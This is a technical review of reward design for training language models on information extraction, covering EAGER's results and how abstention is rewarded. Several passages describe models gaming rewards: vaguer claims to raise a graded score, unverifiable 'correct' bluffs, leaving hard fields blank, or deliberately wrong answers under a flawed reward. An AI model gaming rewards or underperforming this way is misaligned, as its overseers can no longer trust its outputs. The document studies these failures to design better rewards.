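| Data set | Subject | Event types | EventRL | ADELIE | EAGER |
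|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEvents | News | 50 | 15.18 | 18.20 | 21.31 |
| PHEE | Drug side effects | 2 | 52.40 | 52.61 | 60.36 |
| CASIE | Cybersecurity | 5 | 8.90 | 10.90 | 14.66 |
| GENIA 2011 | Biomedicine | 9 | 16.65 | 20.91 | 26.32 |
| GENIA 2013 | Biomedicine | 13 | 16.31 | 19.50 | 23.39 |
| MLEE | Biomedicine | 29 | 11.84 | 16.89 | 23.42 |
| M2E2 | News | 8 | 43.53 | 40.49 | 46.09 |
| Mean | | | 23.54 | 25.64 | 30.79 |

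EAGER leads on every data set and beats ADELIE by 5.15 points on average. However, the paper's appendix has a second set of results, in which EventRL averages 27.40, EAGER averages 30.04, and ADELIE's average is unchanged. In those results, EventRL beats ADELIE and trails EAGER by 2.6 points.

Different distractors may explain the discrepancy. On every data set, EventRL's scores in the table above are within about 0.3 points of those from a run that used only EAGER's accuracy and validity rewards, with fixed distractors. Its scores in the appendix are equally close to those from a run with the same rewards and varied distractors. The appendix may therefore report a version of EventRL that was trained with varied distractors and so already had half of EAGER's improvements.

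The comparison with SFT is less informative. SFT raised GoLLIE-7B's score only from 16.35 to 16.51. For the 13B version, the scores before and after SFT are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven data sets. SFT evidently hardly changed the model, perhaps because the learning rate was very low, at one-twentieth of the rate Li and colleagues used for SFT. EAGER's 14.28-point lead over SFT therefore does not measure its advantage over well-tuned SFT.

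The paper also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a few examples in the prompt. It scored 9.47, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.70. The comparison dates from September 2026, includes no later model, and looks unreliable as a measure of ability. On drug side effects, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 50.27 for finding triggers and GPT-5.4 had only 4.09, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the output format. The scores also depend on each collection's conventions about where a phrase begins and ends. EAGER could learn these from thousands of examples, while GPT-5.4 had to infer them from a few.

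### Which change made the difference

The next table separates the effect of the six-part reward from that of the varied distractors. The simple reward includes only accuracy and validity. The last two columns leave out M2E2, for reasons explained below.

| Reward | Fixed distractors | Varied distractors | Fixed, without M2E2 | Varied, without M2E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 23.56 | 27.36 | 20.2 | 26.9 |
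| All six parts | 22.54 | 30.79 | 19.4 | 28.2 |

With fixed distractors, splitting the reward made the model slightly worse on six of the seven data sets. Adjali and colleagues attribute this to outputs that were too similar for the detailed rewards to have any effect. That explains why the detailed rewards might not help, but not why they would make the model worse.

Separate normalisation may be part of the answer, because when outputs are nearly identical it magnifies small accidental differences in each of the six parts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar effect for rewards from a trained model. Dividing by the standard deviation did harm when the scores were noisy and close together, and skipping that step improved both quality and variety.

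With varied distractors, the six-part reward beat the simple one by an average of 3.4 points, but M2E2 accounts for two-thirds of that gain. On M2E2, the simple reward scored 43.46 with fixed distractors and 30.22 with varied ones, below the 32.14 that GoLLIE-7B scored before training. Much of the six-part reward's apparent benefit therefore comes from avoiding one unexplained failure of the simple reward. On the other six data sets, the six-part reward led by an average of 1.4 points, while varying the distractors added 6.6 points with the simple reward and 8.8 with the six-part one.

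Written guidelines for the event types mattered about as much as the distractors. Without them, EAGER's average fell from 30.79 to 22.61.

Adding any one of the four extra parts to the simple reward raised the average by 1.1 to 1.6 points. On four of the seven data sets, a single addition did better than all four together. Coverage was the best addition for cybersecurity reports and the over-generation penalty was the best for WikiEvents, so the right mixture seems to depend on which errors a model makes on a given kind of text.

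The extra parts of the reward improved argument extraction more than trigger extraction. Adjali and colleagues report average gains of 7.4 points for arguments and 2.1 for triggers, but averaging the gains in their detailed scores gives 4.1 and 2.0.

### Fewer false arguments, more missing ones

Adjali and colleagues also counted errors in the outputs, comparing the simple reward with five others: the four versions with one extra part each, and the full six-part reward. All of them used varied distractors. The table gives the smallest and largest change across the five.

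| Error | Change from the simple reward |
|---|---|
| Extra arguments | −2,086 to −3,917 |
| Extra roles | −1,988 to −3,600 |
| Right phrase in the wrong role | −1,693 to −2,534 |
| Text that is not in the source | −152 to −196 |
| Missing arguments | +430 to +2,422 |
| Missing roles | +222 to +1,080 |

The simple reward's main fault was over-generation. This is expected when a model's scores are low, because F1 then rewards even unlikely guesses. Each part added to the reward reduced over-generation but increased omissions. The groundedness check caused the largest rise in missing arguments, 2,422, which fits its bias towards short records.

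Invented text was a much smaller problem, and it fell by nearly the same amount under all five rewards, including those without a groundedness check, so most of that reduction did not require the check. Role errors also fell under all five, although text matching cannot detect them. The simplest explanation for both results is that the models returned fewer arguments, and so fewer wrong ones of every kind.

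Span precision produced the largest average F1 gain of any single part of the reward, but the number of phrases with wrong boundaries hardly changed. It too may have worked mainly by making the model more selective.

The over-generation penalty removed the most errors, 8,315. The full reward removed 6,639 and increased missing arguments by 956, a smaller increase than either the groundedness check or the over-generation penalty caused on its own. These totals give every error the same weight, and one mistake may count in several categories, since an invented charge is both an extra argument and text that is not in the source. Someone screening case reports for drug side effects might accept a few false arguments to avoid missing one drug, so the reward that leaves the fewest errors could be the wrong choice for them.

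## 2025 to 2026: Rewarding an empty field

EAGER's extra checks increased omissions. To discourage invented values without that increase, a developer has to decide how much reward to give an empty field. Leaving a field empty, or saying that the text does not give the answer, counts as abstention.

### When a guess pays more than a blank

Let p be the probability that the model's best value for a field is right. Filling the field earns p × r_right + (1 − p) × r_wrong on average, and leaving it empty earns r_empty. Filling therefore has the higher expected reward when:

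p > (r_empty − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

| Right value | Wrong value | Empty field | Filling pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0%, so the model should always guess |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100%, so a guess never pays more |

In extraction, an empty field can be the correct answer, as it is for the charge in the sentence about Leeds. Plain field matching treats null like any other value, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It therefore penalizes inventing a value ("armed robbery") the same as wrongly leaving a field blank (omitting "hammers").

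Suppose the model gives "armed robbery" a 40% chance of being the gold value, null a 35% chance and other charges the remaining 25%. Field matching favours "armed robbery", although it is more likely wrong than right. If q is the chance that the field is truly blank and a wrong value costs λ, filling pays only when:

p > (q + λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold in this example rises from 35% to 67.5%, and null becomes the better choice.

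### Zero for "I don't know"

Most of the evidence on such rewards comes from question answering, where "I don't know" is normally not the gold answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It compared this with a two-valued reward that also gives −1 for abstaining. Under the two-valued reward, a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions provides no training signal, because all the scores are equal.

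The models trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A language model judged their answers. The table shows results for an 8B Llama model that could consult retrieved documents. MuSiQue is a harder set whose questions take several steps to answer.

| Test | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| CRAG | Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
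| CRAG | Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| MuSiQue | None | 12.5 | 73.0 | 14.5 |
| MuSiQue | Two-valued reward | 26.1 | 73.7 | 0.2 |
| MuSiQue | Three-valued reward | 15.0 | 15.9 | 69.1 |

On CRAG, the three-valued reward halved the wrong answers but also reduced right answers by 3.7 points. The loss was much larger on MuSiQue, at more than two-fifths of the right answers. Still, the model trained with this reward abstained mainly when it should have. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

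Wei and colleagues also replaced the judge with string matching, and the model stopped giving useful answers, with 3.6% of questions answered wrongly and practically none answered correctly. This happened because answering has a positive expected reward only when p × m exceeds 50%, where p is the probability that the answer is right and m is the share of right answers that the program recognises. Once m falls below one half, even an answer that is certainly right has a negative expected reward. When an extraction reward relies on exact matching, a penalty for wrong values therefore makes rejected synonyms more harmful, because they also train the model to leave the field empty.

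### Turning up the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards of 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They tested IBM's 2B Granite model and a 4B Qwen model on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". The second column shows the threshold calculated from the formula above, and each result gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

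| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The first row shows no abstentions, which is unsurprising because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

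Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48% right and 10.3% wrong, so 82% of the answers it gave were right.

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. A model that could distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones would still have answered some questions at a threshold of 65%. One possible reason is Granite's low average accuracy. It was 46.8% before training, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, less than the 0 or 0.3 for abstaining. Answering everything would earn Qwen 0.35, just above 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so individual scores could be off by ten points either way, but that cannot explain a change from 0 to 100%.

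On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then ran SFT first, with 30% of the gold answers replaced at random by "I don't know", and set the abstention reward to −0.5. The model abstained on 39% of problems, while its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%. An extraction model that fills every field may similarly need SFT on examples with blank fields before a reward for blanks can affect it.

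### Full reward for saying nothing wrong

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave abstention the same reward as a right answer. Its reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if a judging model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so under this formula a guess never gets a higher reward than abstaining.

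The KL penalty, which limits drift from the original model, keeps the model answering. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies the probability of every error-free response by the same factor. If the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% and with "I don't know" 10%, removing the wrong answers leaves 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. If the original model never answers a question correctly, the trained model ends up abstaining on it.

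The results for Qwen3-8B broadly follow this pattern. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge. With a weaker KL penalty, however, the model began to give short, uninformative responses, which rarely contradict anything.

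Chen and colleagues compared their reward, Binary RAR, with VeriScore, a graded score based on the share of claims that the documents support. VeriScore also reduced false claims, but quality on a general chat test fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with only 53.9 under Binary RAR. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes this drop to reward hacking, since a model can raise a graded score by making fewer or vaguer claims. Binary RAR also led to fewer claims, but the ones it removed were mostly false. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

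This reward would be hard to apply to long records. If a record has 40 fields and each value has a 95% chance of being right, only 13% of outputs would have no errors. An empty record would always pass unless the program also compared it with a gold annotation.

### How abstention can spread to every question

Granite's complete abstention fits a theory from August 2026. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal decision-maker would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). But training changes a model in small steps, which can lead to a different policy.

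Let a be the probability that the model answers at all, and v the log-odds of answering, which training adjusts. If q is the chance that the answer is right, v₀ the value of v before training and β the strength of the KL penalty, the push on v is:

a(1 − a) × [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

Inside the brackets, (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected reward for answering, and β(v − v₀) is the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no learning signal from the reward or correction from the KL penalty.

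The collapse happens only if answering everything loses reward on average, abstention is a distinct choice that the model makes during training, and the questions share the parameters behind that choice. When they share parameters, losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. If every question had its own v, training with a weak KL penalty would settle close to the ideal threshold.

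The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops filling in fields, so the problem looks like steady improvement on the training curve.

Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with a 1.5B Qwen model whose first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in control runs, the model kept answering the easy ones. A single 7B run also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more steps, and then recovered.

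GRPO adds a further distortion. If 15 of the 16 outputs in a group abstain and one answers, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong. This is true whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 4.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. The effective confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set it at 82%. Discarding groups with equal rewards, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent the collapse either.

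The theory must be consistent with TruthRL, which did not collapse. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty was 1, so GRPO's distortion made no difference, and that answering may have earned a positive average reward on its training data, especially with retrieved documents. The second explanation is less convincing for the runs without retrieval, where the untrained Qwen model got 30.6% of CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, so its average reward was negative. After training, it still answered a third of them. A negative average reward is evidently not enough on its own to cause collapse, and Che and colleagues built their own training mixtures to meet the theory's conditions.

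Extraction could be vulnerable because JSON creates a similar choice at each field. After the key "charge", the next token begins either a value or null.

The proposed repair is to make the model always answer and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term makes an honest estimate the best choice of c. The weight α must be greater than 1, or the model can gain by answering badly. Without the αY term, a model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average by reporting 0.4, but it would earn 1 by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting 0. With α = 2, trying to answer correctly and reporting 0.4 earns 1.56 on average.

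A program then blanks any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. In the 1.5B runs, the share of questions that passed this threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether a confidence written out by the model would work as well. In extraction, null would have to count as an answer with its own confidence. An accountant who wants no false values and a drug-safety team that wants no omissions could then use the same model with different thresholds.

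### When an empty field is a bluff

A blank is easiest to exploit when nobody can check it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study this kind of reward with a model that has to say whether a program contains a bug. The reply "correct" always earns b, because tests cannot prove a program right. The reply "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input that exposes the bug. On a faulty program, "correct" is a bluff. If attempts to expose the bug succeed with probability p, they earn pr on average, so honesty should survive training when:

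pr/b > 1

Without gold annotations, a program can check that an extracted value appears in the source, but not that a field was correctly left blank. A model trained on such a reward can therefore avoid difficult fields by leaving them blank, much as Shopify's assistant avoided difficult requests by declining them.

The rule also covers abstention. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −λ and abstaining 0. Adding λ to each reward gives r = 1 + λ for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and b = λ for abstaining, and the condition is again p > λ/(1 + λ). On school mathematics, a model with an accuracy of 70.1% should keep answering as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2.3. It kept answering in a single run with a penalty of about 3 but stopped in both runs with a penalty of about 9.

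Training can move the threshold because p may rise during it. In experiments with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewarding attempts based on a check of each one with rewarding them at random, at the model's initial success rate. They ran nine matched pairs with pr/b below 1. Five of the models whose attempts were checked kept making honest attempts, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Those five had improved quickly enough to make honest attempts worthwhile before such attempts disappeared.

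Training on correct programs, for which the unchecked reply "correct" is right, makes the model more likely to give that reply for faulty programs too. Training on truly blank fields could likewise lead it to leave fields blank when they should contain a value. Rewarding the honest reply too highly causes the reverse error. With pr/b at 3, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. In extraction, rewarding filled fields too highly could similarly lead the model to invent values for blank ones.

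Bottman and Oblomkov recommend rewarding attempts generously at first and cutting the reward once the success rate has risen. On harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a final pr/b of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate. Three runs that used the final reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering. If the reward function penalizes wrong values, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves.

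### Answers first, refusals later

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used a related order for questions that a model must answer from supplied documents. In the first stage, 300 questions all had answers in the documents, and the model earned rewards for correct statements and correct citations. In the second stage, half of 3,000 questions had no answer in the documents, and a new reward covered refusals:

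| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 0.5, plus the rewards for correctness | 0 |
| Documents lack the answer | 0 | Up to 1, by similarity to a standard refusal |

This reward treats a refusal as a claim that the documents lack the answer. If they contain it, even a wrong answer earns 0.5 and a refusal earns nothing. To maximise its expected reward, a model that cannot answer correctly should still try unless the chance that the documents lack the answer exceeds one third. The reward therefore teaches the model to recognise missing information, but not to refuse when it is unsure how to interpret information that is there.

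Using both stages gave better-judged refusals than either stage alone for all three models on all three main test sets. The result also depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. A Llama model that didn't went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them, including those it should have refused. The models that did ended up answering between 50% and 80%.

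### An empty list that is often right

Rewards can also favor empty outputs too strongly in extraction itself. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to list the phrases in a generated text that its source does not support. The reward is the character-level F1 between the listed and gold phrases, or 1 if both lists are empty.

An empty list scores 1 if the text has no errors and 0 if it has some. Any phrase scores 0 on a text without errors, and a wrong phrase also scores 0 on a text with errors. The model therefore risks nothing by returning an empty list instead of a doubtful phrase. As GRPO training continued, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

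Lowering the reward for a correct empty list does not help under GRPO, because the rewards for a text without errors take only two values and normalisation cancels any change in the gap between them. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for these texts. The table also includes their results from changing the reward for a correct empty list without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
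|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, advantages halved for texts without errors | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| No division, empty list earns 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No division, empty list earns 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| No division, empty list earns 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Without the division, lowering the reward for an empty list raised recall and reduced precision, as one would expect, although the paper's text describes the opposite trend. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the reward cannot solve the problem, but a reward of 0.5 slightly outperformed ordinary GRPO and came within 1.2 points of their own method.

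Unlike these texts, most forms contain both filled and blank fields, so two outputs for the same form can differ in which kind they get right. In that case, a lower reward for a correct null changes their ranking, and normalisation does not cancel this effect.

### Absent, or just not annotated

Rewarding correct blanks also works only if a blank in the gold annotation means the text contains no such item. If a data set labels only arrests, its annotation for the Leeds sentence has no Attack record, so a model that extracts the attack loses reward, as with the insurer's Weapon category.

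The extraction model in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, called CALON, trains on 84 sources with different annotation habits. For each text, the training data give every requested category one of four labels:

- **Positive**: the text has a gold item of this category.
- **Negative**: the source states that the category does not occur.
- **Closed-world negative**: the source annotates all its categories fully, so a missing item means that the category is absent.
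- **Unknown**: the annotators may simply not have looked for it.

Training leaves unknown categories out of the decision. In texts with unknown categories, it also ignores any phrase without a gold label, because that phrase might belong to one of them. Treating unknown categories as absent instead lowered F1 for entities, relations and events. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the model saw category names without descriptions.

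CALON's rewards of 1, −1 and 0 set the threshold at 50%. The rewards supplement ordinary supervised training, and they mainly improved relation extraction. Instead of using the 50% threshold for the final decision, the developers set a separate cut-off for the probability that a phrase belongs to any requested category. They choose this cut-off after training, much as Che and colleagues postpone abstention until deployment.

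### Blank fields on real forms

*ExtractBench* (Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) requires nulls for unanswered fields and describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense documents such as tax forms. Some of the benchmark's tax schemas have more than 1,300 fields, many for optional schedules that the taxpayer did not file. On dense documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.5% and Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 95.4%.

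The scoring credits correct nulls and treats a missing key as null. Every single-value field therefore counts towards both precision and recall, so an invented value and a wrong blank lower both by the same amount. On the nine fields of the Leeds record, F1 is 8/9, or 0.89, whether the model invents the charge or omits the hammers. This is fairer than the simple count, which penalised the omission slightly more, but neither precision nor recall shows which mistake a system tends to make. Used as a reward, the score could also encourage a model to leave fields blank. An entirely empty record would score 0.60 on a form where 60 of 100 fields should be blank.

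Some fields need a more precise definition of "empty". In the benchmark's scanned forms, an unticked checkbox is false, while a checkbox on a page missing from the filing is null. Gold nulls also need checking, because several systems can overlook the same entry. When most of the systems that proposed gold values returned null but at least one found a value, Zhang and colleagues had the field adjudicated against the page.
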